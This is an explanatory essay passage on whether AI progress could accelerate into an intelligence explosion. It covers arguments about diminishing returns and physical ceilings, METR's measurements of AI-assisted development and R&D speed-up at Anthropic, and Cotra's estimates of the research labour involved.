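An older argument against an intelligence explosion is that a mind gets harder to improve as it gets better. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) starts from a formula by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. If resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is linear. If resistance rises faster than that, growth slows down.

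Benthall gives reasons to expect that prediction, a central ability, will become harder to improve. A system can't improve on perfect calculation or run faster than its hardware allows. It can gather better data only by interacting with the world, which takes time, and thinking can't always speed that up. He also argues that a system can't intelligently improve the assumptions it starts with. This last point is weak, because developers regularly try different designs and keep those that learn best, which amounts to improving a system's starting assumptions. The other limits are real, but today's systems could still be far from them. Benthall says the argument isn't decisive.

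There is direct evidence that AI research gets harder. Tadepalli notes that developers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. But progress doesn't have to slow if the amount of research grows fast enough.

Physical limits would eventually stop all four kinds of growth. One guess, from the LessWrong post that converted computing power into IQ points, is that better chips and algorithms could supply about ten more orders of magnitude of effective compute. That would raise I by 23. From the starting point in the table, growth at a constant rate would take 23 years to reach that limit. Growth would take about 3 years with C′ = I × C, about 2 with C′ = C^(1+a), and about 200,000 years with C′ = C^(1−b). The final level would be the same in all four cases, so feedback would affect only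 how soon AI reached it.

Progress might stop well before that point. Ord lists possible lower ceilings, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and gaps in the available training data. He also notes that a perfect reasoner would still need to do experiments and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. But a ceiling is little reassurance unless it is close, because progress could still accelerate over several orders of magnitude before flattening.

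### Measured speed-ups

METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in early 2025 in which experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools had sped them up. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data suggesting that newer models did save developers time.

Faster programming need not mean faster progress in AI, so METR later studied the rate of progress itself. In late 2026 its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this comes mainly from the models' scores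 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports two possible reasons for the lower number. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other companies do.

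METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, but thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that the redactions also cover its analysis of bottlenecks.

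Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates that doubling the rate of progress would take ten times the research labour. Part of that progress comes from growing training compute, so better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, the labour needed is the square of that speedup, or four to nine times as much. The estimate rises to ten because ideas get harder to find as faster research uses them up.

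If Cotra is right, ten times the research labour has only doubled the rate of progress, so returns to labour are steeply diminishing. Progress still sped up because AI could supply so much more labour. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which agrees with the tenfold estimate, but the 2025 trial showed how badly people can misjudge such speed-ups.

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One doubling is too little evidence for such a forecast. The index rises in a roughly straight line when effective compute grows at a constant rate, so a steeper line could mean that research keeps speeding up as AI improves, or that AI has taken over much of the programming, a gain companies can make only once. If research keeps speeding up, the line should keep getting steeper over the next year.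 But an unchanged slope would not show that AI had stopped helping, because by Cotra's reasoning its contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.
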